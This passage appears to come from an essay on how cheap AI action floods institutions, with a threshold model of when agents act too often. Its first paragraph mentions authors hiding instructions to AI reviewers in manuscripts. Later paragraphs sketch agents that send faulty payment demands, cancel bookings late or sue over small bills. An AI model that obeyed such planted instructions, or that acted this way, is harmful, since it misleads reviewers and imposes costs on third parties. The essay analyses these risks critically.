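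Receivers can use AI to read submissions as fast as senders can use it to write them. British planners have used it to sort public comments, and Brazilian officials have used it to detect fake medical certificates. One large AI conference has tried out AI reviews of submitted papers. Wang and colleagues report that some authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, so a person may need to check the AI's work. Current guidance also bars American federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so they can't use it to respond faster to plaintiffs who write faster with it.

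Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to respond first by making services harder to use, for example with fees or limits, because these can start within weeks, while redesigning a service may take years. They recommend identifying the most exposed services before a surge begins, especially those that offer large sums and have relied on complicated forms to limit demand.

### Decisions an agent is likely to take too often

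Frequent action is excessive when its benefit to the actor doesn't cover both the actor's cost and the harm to others. If each act costs the actor c and does harm h to others, the number of such acts in the threshold model is

N(F(c + h) − F(c)).

In the earlier example, people add 800 acts worth only 10 each when the cost of acting falls to 5. If each act did 30 of harm to others, all 800 would be excessive. An agent is therefore most likely to act too often when its user has many things that are barely worth doing and someone else bears the consequences.

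Low cost and harm to others are enough to cause the problem, but slow feedback makes it much larger. Suppose a clerk sends 20 demands for payment a day and an agent sends 1,000, both following the same faulty rule. If nobody notices for 60 days, the clerk will have sent 1,200 wrong demands and the agent 60,000. If the agent's owner notices within a day, the agent will have sent only 1,000, fewer than the clerk sends in 60 days.

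The last feature is whether anyone can undo the act. An agent that reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four of them the same morning causes little trouble, although it has acted five times for one dinner. If it cancels at eight in the evening, the restaurants can't fill the tables. The user saves the same effort either way and may never learn that the late cancellations left tables empty.

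A firm that lets an AI agent sue over small unpaid bills combines all four features. Each claim costs the firm little, but the customer has to find the time or money to answer it. A court may take months to reach a contested claim. Customers who owed nothing may pay at once out of fear, and the firm will record those payments as proof that its claims were valid.
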